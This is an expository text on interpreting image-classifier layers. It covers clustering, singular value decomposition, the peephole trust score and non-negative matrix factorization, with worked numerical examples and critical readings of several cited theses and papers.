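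A Gaussian mixture model treats the rows as random draws from k bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, share of the rows and covariance matrix. The covariance matrix sets the cloud's width in every direction, so the clusters can be stretched and tilted ellipsoids. The model measures distance relative to this width, so a row 3 units from a centre is close if the cloud is wide in that direction and far if it is narrow. Fitting alternates between calculating each row's probability of belonging to each cloud and updating the clouds with those probabilities as weights.

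The extra flexibility requires more parameters. With 64 units, each covariance matrix has 2,080 separate entries, so ten clusters require estimating 20,800 entries from 10,000 images. Reducing the activations to ten principal components first leaves 55 entries per cluster.

### Comparing a clustering with the labels

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well two groupings of the same items agree. It looks at pairs of items and counts how many pairs are together in both groupings. It then corrects this count for the number expected by chance. Suppose a layer's activations for three ones and three sevens fall into two clusters:

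| | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Ones | 2 | 1 |
| Sevens | 0 | 3 |

Six images make 15 pairs. Six pairs share a digit, seven share a cluster (one pair in A and six in B), and four share both. If the cluster assignments were shuffled at random, the expected number sharing both would be 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8. The index takes the average of 6 and 7, which is 6.5, as the maximum. So

ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32.

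Labelling each cluster with its most common digit would classify five of the six images correctly, or 83%, which looks much better than an ARI of 0.32. But splitting clusters never lowers that percentage, and it reaches 100% when every image has its own cluster. The ARI has no such bias, although it penalizes splits that may be sensible. If a clustering divided each of ten equally common digits into two equal halves, every cluster would contain a single digit, but the ARI would be only about 0.64. The full table of labels against clusters is therefore worth checking before calling a low ARI a failure.

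### Choosing the number of clusters

The total squared distance within clusters can't be used on its own to choose k, because the best achievable total never increases as k grows. A common approach is to plot the total against k and look for an elbow where the improvement slows. Another is to compute each row's silhouette, (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the row's mean distance to the other members of its cluster and b is its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. An average silhouette close to 1 indicates tight, well-separated clusters.

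Both measures can make unclustered data look clustered. If a layer's activations are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, k-means with k = 2 cuts the line in the middle, and the two centres account for 75% of the variance. The average silhouette is about 0.63, which many people would accept as evidence of real groups. Repeating the experiment with new images gives almost the same cut, so a stable clustering isn't proof of separate groups either.

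The gap statistic tests whether k clusters are justified by running the same clustering on artificial data spread evenly over the range of the real activations. If k clusters fit the real data no better than the artificial data, there is no reason to prefer k clusters to one. For Gaussian mixtures, the Bayesian information criterion plays a similar role by favoring good fit and penalizing each extra parameter. It assumes that each cluster is Gaussian, so it may split a single curved group into several clusters.

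In practice, researchers often choose the number of clusters, k, partly by eye. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided the 512 latent dimensions of a face-generating network into 20 clusters after looking at the tree and the silhouettes. For an image classifier, setting k to the number of classes is reasonable for checking whether the layer separates the classes, but the clustering then can't show how many groups there are.

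### Image clusters and the labels

Girish, Singh and Ralescu (2019) turned to clustering in *Unsupervised clustering based understanding of CNN*, a three-page workshop paper, because convolutional networks are hard to interpret, which makes potential users sceptical, for example in medical diagnosis. It is not very surprising if the clusters in a late layer match the classes, because the network was trained on the labels, even though the clustering algorithm does not use them. The last layer computes the class scores from the penultimate activations, so those activations have to differ between classes if the network is accurate. Neural collapse makes the class groups still tighter.

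The network's accuracy is therefore a baseline for judging late-layer clusters. A ten-class network with 98.25% test accuracy will give an ARI of about 0.96 if the clusters copy its predictions and its errors are spread evenly over the classes. At 83.59% accuracy, the ARI would be about 0.67. An ARI close to these values adds little information beyond the accuracy. It helps to compare the clusters with the predicted classes as well as the true ones, especially for misclassified images. Clustering the raw pixels gives a lower reference point, since some digits are easy to tell apart without a network.

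The two accuracies come from Krug (2024), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation that trained the same small convolutional design on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Each network has two convolutional layers of 128 filters, followed directly by the ten class scores, and 194,954 parameters in all. Krug's method starts from groups that are already known and asks how similar their activations are:

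1. Average a layer's activations over all the images in a group, such as one class. The result is the group's neuron activation profile.
2. Subtract the average of all the profiles, so that each profile shows how the group differs from the rest.
3. Measure the Euclidean distance between every two profiles.
4. Merge the closest profiles step by step into a tree. Krug uses complete linkage, which defines the distance between two clusters as the distance between their two most distant members.

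Grouping MNIST images by class gives a tree with only ten leaves and doesn't require choosing a number of clusters. The tree shows which digits have similar activations in a layer, but it can't show subgroups within a digit, such as two kinds of seven.

The subtraction in step 2 makes individual units easier to read. In a demonstration on a dense MNIST network with some activations artificially altered, 20 units were strongly active for every digit. The subtraction revealed that they were relatively weak for 4 and 9 and relatively strong for 3 and 5. It leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but changes cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) substantially. In Krug's example with three profiles of two units each, the cosine distances ranged from 0.004 to 0.121 before the subtraction and from 1.29 to 1.69 after it.

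Chouman and colleagues did a similar calculation for a CIFAR-10 classifier with three convolutional layers and 84.66% test accuracy. They described each class by the average activations of the 128 filters in the last convolutional layer and compared the classes by cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.86 between vehicles, 0.85 between animals and 0.72 between a vehicle and an animal. Cat and dog were the most similar pair, at 0.97, and airplane and frog were the least similar, at 0.59. The average activations are never negative and were not centred, so all the similarities are fairly high, as in Krug's example before the subtraction.

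Krug argues that a network has learned meaningful concepts if the similarities between its activations match human expectations. The vehicle and animal groups do match them, and the network was never given those two categories. But vehicles also resemble each other in outline and background, so some of the grouping may already be present in the pixels. Krug also computes profiles of the input images, which can be used to test this directly. If they produce the same tree as the hidden layer, the tree isn't evidence that the network learned the categories.

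Averaging works only if the members of a group are aligned. Krug placed MNIST digits at random positions in a larger frame, and the average images no longer showed recognizable digits. Shifting each image to centre the pixel with the most influence on the prediction restored most of the shapes. But the sevens were aligned at two different places, the foot of the diagonal stroke and the corner near the top, and their average mixed the two patterns. Similarly, if a class contains two distinct groups in a hidden layer, its profile can fall between them and may describe neither.

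Alignment also affects how many images a profile requires. For the digit zero at the input layer, when the digits were centred, the average of about 1% of the images (some 60 zeros) looked the same as the full average. When the digits were randomly positioned, the average resembled the full one only at 56.2% of the images, the largest subset tested. Once these digits were aligned, about 10% of the images were enough for a visually identical average.

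One can look for new groups inside a class by clustering its images separately. Krug discusses this option but warns that choosing a layer is difficult, because early layers contain only simple patterns and late layers may mainly reproduce the classes. Grouping images by error, with one profile for each combination of true and predicted class, avoids this problem. These profiles could show, for example, whether fours mistaken for nines have activations closer to those of correctly classified fours or nines. The MNIST network makes only 175 errors on the test set, about two for each of the 90 possible confusions, so most of its error profiles would be unreliable. The Fashion-MNIST network makes about 1,640 errors and confuses some classes far more than others. Its accuracy on shirts is only 62.3%, which leaves many misclassified shirts to study.

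### Groups of channels

Correlation is usually a better measure than plain distance for clustering channels. Rescaling a channel doesn't change its correlations, so the arbitrary scales that distort an SVD have no effect.

Chouman and colleagues present the Manifestation Unit Protocol, a format for storing facts about a network's components so that people can query them in ordinary language. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, they averaged each filter's activations over all positions in each of the 10,000 test images. They then computed the correlation ρ between each pair of filters in the same layer and clustered the filters by Ward's method, using 1 − |ρ| as the distance. They list the number of clusters only as "per-layer".

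Because the distance 1 − |ρ| uses the absolute value of the correlation, it places two filters with a correlation of −0.9 as close together as two with +0.9, so a cluster can contain filters that are active on opposite sets of images. Ward's merging cost also assumes Euclidean distances. Since 1 − |ρ| is generally not Euclidean, the height of a merge does not measure the added spread within clusters. If the aim is to find channels that are active together, using 1 − ρ with average linkage, which merges clusters by the mean distance between their members, would avoid both problems.

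In the same study, Chouman and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images per class and set to zero eight filters chosen for how selectively they respond to that class. Accuracy fell by 38.3 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 points for eight random filters. The gap between chosen and random filters was 11.2 points with three filters, 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight, which suggests that a class depends on many filters at once. The experiment shows that class-selective filters matter, but because the filters were not chosen by cluster membership, it leaves open whether the Ward clusters correspond to anything the network uses. Chouman and colleagues say that their labels for correlated filters describe statistical co-activation, not causal mechanisms.

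Hod and colleagues tested clusters directly in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They treated a network as a graph, with units as nodes and links based on either the weights or the correlations between activations. They then used spectral clustering to divide the graph into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. This method computes a few eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, uses them as coordinates for the units, and groups the units by those coordinates. Hod and colleagues ablated these groups and random groups for comparison, and found that some of the clustered groups were important to the network's performance, even when the graph used only the weights. Building a graph from weights requires no images, so those groups can't be a product of the image set. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues also study groups of units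 through activation patterns and ablations in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020).

The random groups in such a comparison should be the same size as the cluster, come from the same layer, and have similar average activations. Setting a very active channel to zero changes the next layer's input more than removing one that rarely responds, so a cluster compared with less active groups can look important only because its channels are more active.

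### From clusters to what the network uses

Clustering does not take into account how later layers use the activations. In the four-image example from the SVD calculations, the activations were (5, 5), (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 4), and the difference between the class scores was channel 1 minus channel 2. The best k-means solution with two clusters separates either image 1 or image 2 from the other three. Either way, images 3 and 4 end up in the same cluster, although the network assigns them to opposite classes. Replacing the activations of each image in that cluster with the cluster mean makes the difference between the class scores zero for all three.

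A useful first test on a real network is to make the same replacement, swapping each image's activations for its cluster mean, then run the remaining layers and count how many predictions change. If many change, the clusters leave out information that the predictions depend on. In the penultimate layer, however, ten clusters that match the ten classes will nearly always leave most predictions unchanged, so the test is more informative in earlier layers or for groups within a class.

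Hard assignment also loses information when patterns overlap. In Chouman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, filter 81 of the last convolutional layer has a selectivity of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats, so assigning it only to dogs omits its association with cats. Single-class assignment still helped in choosing which filters to amplify. When they tried to change a prediction from dog to cat by amplifying every filter associated with cats, including shared ones like this, the probability of "dog" sometimes went up. Amplifying only filters that respond most strongly to the target class, with eight filters amplified 30 to 70 times, changed the prediction to that class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 58.9% without the restriction. Most of the remaining failures were between classes in the same broad category, such as airplane to automobile, where many filters respond to both.

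Gaussian mixture probabilities don't measure how much of each pattern an image contains. A probability of 0.5 for each of two clusters means that, under the model, the image is equally likely to have come from either one. If five parts can each be present or absent independently, there are 32 possible combinations, so a clustering needs up to 32 groups to represent what five separate scores could.

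## Combining singular vectors with clusters

When k-means compares two images across all of a layer's units, a difference that doesn't affect the next layer counts as much as one that determines the class. One remedy is to project the activations onto a few singular vectors and cluster the resulting scores. The outcome depends on whether the singular vectors come from the activation matrix or from the next layer's weights.

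### Axes from activations and axes from weights

SVD of the activations finds the directions in which the data vary most, while SVD of the weights needs no images and finds the directions that the layer amplifies most. For a dense layer with weight matrix W, the factorization W = PΣQᵀ pairs each input direction (a column of Q) with an output direction (a column of P). An input of length 1 along the i-th column of Q produces an output of length σᵢ, the i-th singular value, along the i-th column of P. If σᵢ is zero, the layer discards that input direction, however much the inputs vary along it.

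The leading directions of the activation SVD and the weight SVD can be orthogonal. In the four-image example, with activations (5, 5), (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 4), the activation SVD put 80% of the variance on (1, 1)/√2. Suppose the next layer has a single unit that computes channel 1 minus channel 2, so its weight matrix is the row (1, −1). The weight SVD then returns (1, −1)/√2 with a singular value of √2, and the layer maps (1, 1)/√2 to zero. Projecting the four images onto the weight direction gives 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41. K-means with two clusters separates images 3 and 4 on these projections, but grouped them together on the raw activations.

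Weight SVD ignores the data. It ranks a direction that the layer multiplies by 10 above one that it multiplies by 1, even if the images vary by only 0.01 along the first and by 1 along the second. In that case, the first direction changes the layer's output by 0.1 and the second changes it by 1. Factoring the layer's centred outputs before ReLU would account for both the weights and the data.

The arbitrary scale of each channel affects the weights too. Suppose one unit has a weight of 1 on channel 1 and a second unit has a weight of 2 on channel 2, so the leading direction is channel 2. Dividing channel 1's filter and bias by 10 and multiplying the first unit's weight by 10 changes no prediction, but channel 1 becomes the leading direction and would be the one kept if only one were retained.

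A rank that suits a network's activations may not suit its weights. *Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks* (2021) reports an SVD of the feature vectors of ResNet-50, a much larger network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As training went on, fewer than ten singular values became much larger than the rest. The network's weight matrices could have a much flatter spectrum than its activations.

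### Unfolding a convolutional layer

The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, which must be reshaped into a matrix before applying SVD. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) flattens each filter into one row. With d filters of k by k weights over c input channels, the matrix has d rows and ck² columns. Its right singular vectors are patterns the size of a filter, and the layer applies the same matrix to every patch of its input.

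For the 32 filters of the simple digit network, the matrix is 32 by 9 and has at most nine nonzero singular values. All 32 channels are therefore weighted sums of the same nine maps before the bias and ReLU. Praggastis and colleagues draw these nine maps for an MNIST network whose first layer also has 32 filters of 3 by 3.

The alternative to flattening the filters is a single matrix that acts on the whole image, with a row for every filter at every output position. It computes the same outputs but gives the second convolutional layer of VGG-16 about 3.2 million singular values instead of 64. To choose between the two, Praggastis and colleagues used a measure from Martin and Mahoney, who had found that the weight matrices of well-trained networks tend to have heavy-tailed spectra. The measure combines the shape of each layer's tail with the layer's largest eigenvalue to predict test accuracy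 without test data. Across three families of ImageNet networks, it predicted accuracy considerably better with the flattened filters than with the whole-image matrix.

That is a good reason to think the flattened matrix captures what training put into the weights, but it is little evidence about whether a person can interpret the singular vectors. The flattened matrix also treats patches as separate inputs, although neighbouring patches share pixels, so its singular values don't measure how much the layer amplifies a whole image.

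To connect directions with classes, Praggastis and colleagues take the dot product of each patch with a singular vector, multiply it by the singular value and average the result over the image. They call a direction significant for a class if this average exceeds a threshold for at least 75% of the class's images. Using 50 images per digit, they found ten significant directions in the second convolutional layer of their MNIST network. At least one was significant for all ten digits. Another responded to large black areas, most strongly where black lay just to the left of white, and a third responded to white regions with narrow black bands around the edges. They concluded that part of the layer sorts images by how much background they contain. They also synthesized images to maximize the two strongest directions in the first dense layer, which produced an S-curve and a figure eight.

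These labels are based on appearance and correlation. They also depend on the sign of each singular vector, which is arbitrary. The analysis counts only positive averages, so it could omit a direction because of the sign the software assigned. Running the analysis on both signs would fix this.

### The peephole method, step by step

Manovi and colleagues designed the peephole method, which uses weight SVD, to judge whether a single prediction deserves trust. The version in Manovi's thesis works as follows for a dense layer that computes Wx + b:

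1. Append the bias. Writing b as an extra column of the weights gives one matrix, [W | b], which acts on the input x with an extra entry of 1.
2. Factor this matrix by SVD, and keep the κ right singular vectors with the largest singular values.
3. Project. The dot products of (x, 1) with these vectors are κ numbers, called the corevector.
4. Standardize each of the κ numbers to mean 0 and variance 1 over the training images, then cluster the corevectors by k-means, Ward's method or a Gaussian mixture. The single-layer version uses as many clusters as there are classes.
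5. Turn distances into support. If a new image lies at distance d꜀ from cluster c, its support for that cluster is exp(−d꜀) divided by the sum of the same expression over all clusters.

With three clusters at distances 1, 2 and 4, the supports are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

The corevector describes the layer's input along the directions the layer amplifies most. The singular values only determine which directions step 2 keeps. Standardizing then gives those directions the same spread, so k-means gives equal weight to the most amplified direction and the ninth. The bias included in step 1 can only influence which directions the SVD selects, because it adds the same constant to every image's score on a given direction, and standardizing removes that constant.

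In step 5, adding the same constant to every distance leaves the supports unchanged, so distances of 101, 102 and 104 give exactly the same supports as 1, 2 and 4. An image far from every cluster can therefore receive high support for one of them, which is a drawback in a score meant to flag unusual inputs.

Manovi derives two scores from the supports. The agreement score is the share of images whose nearest cluster corresponds to the class the network predicts. The confidence score is the support for the predicted class, and the user decides how high it must be before accepting the prediction. Although the clustering doesn't use labels, Manovi uses them to choose κ, by comparing clusters with true classes, and to interpret the clusters, by tabulating how often each class occurs in each one.

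### Nine directions in VGG8b

Manovi applied the method to the penultimate dense layer of VGG8b, trained separately on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Replacing the layer's weights with their rank-9 approximation reduced accuracy by less than 0.1% on both datasets. The thesis reports 1,024 directions in total, but its architecture table lists 512 outputs for this layer, in which case the matrix has at most 512 nonzero singular values. Nine directions are less than 2% of either total.

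The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between clusters and true classes also rose steeply as κ grew, and levelled off at a κ of about 9 or 10 on both datasets for all three clustering methods. Accuracy stabilized at the same value of κ.

Nine is also one less than the number of classes, which is the number of dimensions neural collapse predicts for activations. Finding it in the weights is a separate result, since weight SVD is defined without reference to the classes. It suggests that, by the end of training, the layer amplifies the directions that separate the classes more than any others. The rank-9 replacement is also better evidence than a cluster plot, because it involves changing the network and measuring the effect. But overall accuracy can stay level while some predictions become correct and others become wrong, so counting changed predictions would be a stricter test.

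Manovi reports ARI values of 0.95 or more, and their size calls for more caution. With ten equally common classes and evenly spread errors, an ARI of 0.95 requires about 97.7% of the images to be in the right cluster. Clusters that matched the test predictions of Nøkland and Eidnes's wider VGG8B would reach only about 0.90 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.87 on CIFAR-10. The reported values are therefore more plausible for images the network was trained on than for new ones.

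### What agreement between clusters and network means

Crossing right and wrong predictions with agreement and disagreement gives four cases, which Manovi interprets as follows:

| | Nearest cluster agrees | Nearest cluster disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction correct | The layer's geometry supports the prediction | Borderline or unstable representation |
| Prediction wrong | Consistent but mistaken, perhaps from class overlap or biased data | Neither the decision nor the representation is reliable |

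On both datasets, most images were in the top left cell. Disagreement was concentrated in similar classes, such as cat and dog or shirt and top. Gaussian mixtures agreed with the network most often. The bottom row is harder to read because the thesis's table defines one of the codes as "wrong with agreement", but the discussion a page later counts the same code as disagreement.

Manovi takes the high agreement as a sign that the clusters capture the network's reasoning. But two accurate classifiers will often agree even if they have nothing else in common, which weakens that inference. If each is 92% accurate and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.6% of images, so they agree at least that often. Shared mistakes add less than 0.1 percentage points if the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. (The 92% is an illustration, not VGG8b's accuracy.) An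 observed agreement of 95% would then be about two thirds of the way from this baseline to perfect agreement.

Disagreement between the two unrelated classifiers would also be a useful sign of error. The first classifier is right 99.9% of the time when they agree, but only 48% of the time when they disagree. Being able to flag errors this way therefore doesn't prove that the second classifier reflects how the first one works.

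The wrong predictions are more informative. If the errors were independent, the cluster would match a given wrong prediction less than 1% of the time, so matching half of them would be strong evidence that the clusters follow the network, not just the true classes. However, the corevectors come from activations only two layers before the class scores, and almost any competent readout of those activations would share many of the network's mistakes. A useful control would cluster nine random projections of the same activations, or nine corevectors from a second network trained from a different random initialization. If either agreed with the original network equally often, the agreement would not be evidence of anything specific to the directions that the original layer amplifies.

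Manovi answers part of this objection in advance, saying that the agreement score is a probe of internal consistency, not a rival classifier, and that high agreement "does not guarantee correctness". This is a fair answer to anyone who takes agreement as proof that a prediction is right, but it doesn't settle whether the clusters describe the computation. The output of any accurate network should be consistent with a summary of its late activations, whatever happens inside the network.

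### Blending two images

Manovi also tested how the scores change as an image of one class gradually turns into an image of another. Each test image was a pixel-by-pixel mixture of two images from different classes, (1 − ϑ)x′ + ϑx″, with ϑ running from 0 to 1. The thesis shows six transitions for Fashion-MNIST, such as sandal to coat, and one for CIFAR-10, ship to deer. The original images were typical of their classes, and the classes had cluster centres close together.

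The network's softmax probabilities switched almost abruptly, at a ϑ of about 0.4 to 0.5 for sandal to coat. The cluster supports crossed gradually and began to fall before the predicted class changed. Manovi interprets this as earlier awareness of ambiguity.

Much of the contrast may come from the formulas. Suppose the difference between two logits falls steadily from 20 to −20 as ϑ goes from 0 to 1 along a blend. Softmax turns this steady change into a sharp drop in probability, from 0.99 to 0.01 as ϑ goes from about 0.39 to 0.61. Dividing the logits by 10 first makes the probability fall from 0.88 to 0.12 over the whole range, without changing any prediction.

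The k-means supports can't be sharp when the centres are close. By the triangle inequality, an image's distances to two centres differ by at most the distance between the centres. If the centres are 3 apart, one support can be at most e³ ≈ 20 times the other, so the larger is at most about 95% of their sum. It would be fairer to compare the cluster supports with rescaled softmax probabilities on randomly chosen pairs of images.

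### Maps across layers

A single layer doesn't show how the decision developed, so Manovi extends the method to several layers. The number of clusters no longer has to match the number of classes. Each cluster instead has a mix of labels, taken from its training images. If a cluster contains 70 cats, 25 dogs and 5 deer, a new image assigned to it receives support of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for those classes. The supports from successive layers form a table with one row per class and one column per layer. Manovi calls this a classification map, or a conceptogram if the rows are broader concepts such as "fur" or "wheel".

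The first maps show CIFAR-10 images in VGG16, a much larger network than VGG8b, with columns for the last three convolutional layers and the first two dense ones. In a correctly classified example with a softmax probability above 0.99, support was first spread across related classes, then narrowed to the right one. In an equally confident error, competing classes still had support in the intermediate layers. These are single examples, but figures from tuning the method show the same trend with depth. For each layer, Manovi looked for the smallest share of images that must be rejected to raise accuracy on the rest by a set margin. With one of the two rejection scores, that share was 44% in the earliest of the five layers and 7% in the last.

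Manovi lists 100,352 inputs (14 × 14 × 512) for each layer in the last convolutional block, which corresponds to the whole-image matrix that Praggastis and colleagues reject. If convolutions wrap around at the borders, the singular vectors of such a matrix are waves across the entire grid. Zero padding disturbs this pattern without removing it. A convolutional corevector therefore measures something closer to the strength of a grid-wide wave than to the presence of a local part such as an ear.

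Manovi scores an image by the cosine similarity between its map and the average map of reliably classified training images in its predicted class. The score runs from 0 to 1. Late layers dominate it because their columns are concentrated on fewer classes. With ten classes, a column entirely on one class has a squared length of 1, compared with 0.1 for a column spread evenly over all ten.

The main tests used VGG16 on CIFAR-100. The results are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen normal case scores higher than a randomly chosen problem case, and guessing gives 0.5. The baselines include the network's largest softmax probability; feature squeezing, which filters the input image and reruns the network; and a supervised detector that measures the Mahalanobis distance from an image's activations to those of each class.

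| Problem cases | Peephole score | Largest softmax probability | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions on ordinary images | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Mildly corrupted images | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.64 (Mahalanobis) |
| Severely corrupted images | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 (Mahalanobis) |
| Photographs of places | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 (Mahalanobis) |
| Street-view house numbers | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.89 (feature squeezing) |
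| BIM attack | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.87 (feature squeezing) |
| PGD attack | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.92 (Mahalanobis) |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 (feature squeezing) |
| DeepFool attack | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 (Mahalanobis) |

On ordinary images, the maps from all those layers separated right from wrong predictions slightly worse than the softmax probability alone. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, though, the maps also accept 64% of the wrong ones, compared with 65% for the softmax probability. It is not yet known whether combining the two scores would work better, and Manovi proposes this for future work.

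The peephole score did best on corrupted images. Its lead over the Mahalanobis detector shrank from 0.06 to 0.03 as the corruption became more severe, contrary to the thesis's claim that the lead grows. This arguably makes the method more useful, since mild corruption is harder to notice. The supervised detector was better on images from entirely different datasets, but its unsupervised version was much worse than the peephole score on VGG16, at 0.44 on places and 0.76 on house numbers.

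The softmax probability does worse than guessing on BIM and PGD because both attacks make many small changes to the pixels that push the network towards a wrong answer, and they tend to leave it very confident. The peephole score takes about 2.6 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 23 for the Mahalanobis detector and 270 for feature squeezing. However, these attacks target only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the peephole score could also try to keep it high, which can sharply reduce a detector's performance.

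Manovi describes low scores under attack as a collapse of the internal reasoning that the output hides. But the network computed its wrong answer from the same activations that the map summarizes. If the late columns show little support for that answer, the information that produced it was in directions the corevectors dropped or in differences within a cluster. On this reading, a low score is a good sign of an attack because the map no longer reflects the decision. The adversarial results therefore support the method as a detector but count against it as an account of how the network decides.

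The individual examples are weaker evidence than the dataset figures. For an image attacked with PGD in a vision transformer, the thesis gives a score of 0.28 in the main text but 0.72 in the appendix table that is supposed to report the same case in full. The maps for VGG16 are also based on little data per cluster. Its first dense layer uses 1,717 clusters for 40,000 training images, so each cluster's support for 100 classes is estimated from about 23 images.

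### MobileNetV2 and satellite telemetry

MobileNetV2, which Barrancos studied with the peephole method in a 2025 thesis, differs from VGG8b in that many of its convolutions are depthwise, meaning that each filter reads only one input channel. If one writes such a layer as a matrix over all channels, without the bias, every row has its nonzero weights in columns that no other row uses. The rows are therefore perpendicular, and SVD returns the original filters, ordered by the size of their weights. It can't combine channels in these layers, although combining them was the reason for using directions instead of single channels. The 1 by 1 convolutions between the depthwise layers do mix channels, so they are a more sensible place for a peephole.

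*On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2026) applies peepholes to a convolutional autoencoder instead of a classifier. The network has about two million parameters and learns to reconstruct normal readings from a satellite's four reaction wheels, so a large reconstruction error signals a fault. The peephole is attached to the layer that compresses each window of readings to 256 numbers, and it uses 50 directions and 50 clusters. Its labels are the type of fault, such as a spike or a constant offset, or the wheel affected. The clusters get their labels from examples of each synthetic fault. The rows of a map can therefore be any property for which labelled examples exist, and the peephole acts as a small supervised classifier. Capelli and colleagues prefer it to an extra neural network because it needs fewer resources to run on board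 and is easier to inspect.

### Ranking by gradients, or clustering first

Two methods from 2023, developed on larger image networks, start from the activations and add the missing information in different ways. Graziani and colleagues factor a layer's activations by SVD, rank the singular vectors by gradients, and refine them by clustering. The gradient of a class score measures how fast the score changes with each activation, so its dot product with a direction gives the score's sensitivity along that direction. In the four-image example, the gradient of the logit difference is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the first component and parallel to the second, so the ranking by gradients reverses the ranking by variance.

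Variance still determines which directions can be ranked, and the gradient still describes only small changes. If ReLU holds a unit at zero, the gradient through that unit is zero, although a larger change in the same direction could activate the unit and alter the predicted class.

In multi-dimensional concept discovery, Vielhaben and colleagues reverse the order: they cluster the activations first, then fit a separate subspace of one or more directions to each cluster. This avoids a problem that SVD has with overlapping patterns. Suppose one pattern produces the activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and another produces (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), so the patterns lie along two lines 45 degrees apart. An uncentred SVD of all six rows puts its first direction at about 32 degrees, between the two lines, and its second perpendicular to the first, so neither direction matches a pattern. Fitting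 one direction to each cluster recovers both lines exactly.

The groups have to be correct, and k-means would tend to group these six rows by strength unless we first divide each row by its length. For patterns that span two or more dimensions, the clustering has to look for rows that share a subspace, not just rows that are close together.

The fitted subspaces may not be perpendicular, so projecting an activation onto each one separately doesn't give each pattern's share. For example, the activation (3, 2) has a dot product of 3 with (1, 0), but it is the sum of one unit of (1, 0) and two units of (1, 1). Solving for both amounts together gives the correct split, which is unique as long as no subspace shares a direction with the span of the others. In the penultimate layer, each part contributes separately to the logits. If the logit difference is channel 1 minus channel 2, the first part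 of (3, 2) contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, for a total difference of 1.

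## Non-negative and sparse decompositions

Fitting a separate subspace to each cluster can recover overlapping patterns only if the clustering has first found the right groups. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) searches for such patterns directly by requiring all components and scores to be non-negative. Sparse autoencoders instead limit how many components can contribute to each row, which lets them use more components than the layer has channels.

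### Parts that add but cannot cancel

NMF approximates the activation matrix A by UW, choosing U and W to

minimize ‖A − UW‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and the inequalities apply to every entry. There is no centring step, because subtracting the means would create negative numbers. ReLU outputs are never negative, so, as *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) points out, NMF suits such layers naturally.

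NMF components can only add, so one component cannot subtract another's excess as it can in an SVD. If a row of A has a zero in some channel and the fit is exact, every component with a positive score in that row must also be zero in that channel. ReLU produces many zeros, which push each component towards using only a few channels.

Suppose a layer has three channels. A horizontal bar activates channels 1 and 2 equally, and a diagonal stroke activates channels 2 and 3 equally. Four images contain the bar, the diagonal, both or neither:

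| Image contains | Activations | NMF scores (bar, diagonal) | PCA scores (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | (2, 2, 0) | 2, 0 | 0, 1.41 |
| Diagonal | (0, 2, 2) | 0, 2 | 0, −1.41 |
| Both | (2, 4, 2) | 2, 2 | 2.45, 0 |
| Neither | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0 | −2.45, 0 |

NMF with two components returns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which are the bar and the diagonal. PCA returns (1, 2, 1)/√6, which accounts for 75% of the variance, and (1, 0, −1)/√2, which accounts for 25%. The first PCA component measures the combined amount of the two parts in an image, and the second measures the bar minus the diagonal. Neither score alone is enough to tell whether the bar is present, since component 2 is zero both for the image with both parts and for the empty one. Both methods reproduce all four rows exactly once PCA adds the means back, so reconstruction error cannot be used to choose between them.

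NMF finds the parts here because each of them appears alone in some image. If every image mixed them, with activations such as (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2), either the bar and the diagonal or those two mixtures would be valid components. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), which uses NMF to explain image classifiers, notes that the factorization is generally not unique. In a digit classifier, NMF may therefore merge two strokes that always occur together.

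NMF's components also depend on k. With k = 1, the best component for the four images is proportional to (1, 2, 1), the sum of the two parts. With k = 2, the two parts replace it. Raising k in an SVD adds components without changing the earlier ones, so one SVD is enough for every k, while NMF needs a new run for each.

NMF is less sensitive than SVD to the arbitrary scale of each channel. If the fit is exact and channel 1 becomes 10 times larger, the bar becomes (10, 1, 0) and every score stays the same. If the fit is not exact, the squared error gives more weight to channels with large activations, and the components shift towards them.

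Non-negativity prevents components from cancelling in the activations, but they can still cancel in the class scores. If a logit difference is channel 1 minus channel 3, one unit of the bar component adds 1 and one unit of the diagonal component subtracts 1. In the image with both parts, these contributions cancel even though both components are present.

### The update procedure

The classic algorithm, which Lee and Seung published, starts with random positive numbers in U and W and alternates two steps:

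U ← U × (AWᵀ) / (UWWᵀ)

W ← W × (UᵀA) / (UᵀUW)

Here × and / between the matrices work entry by entry. The first step multiplies each score by the ratio of the component's dot product with the actual row to its dot product with the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction contains too little of the component, the ratio exceeds 1 and the score grows.

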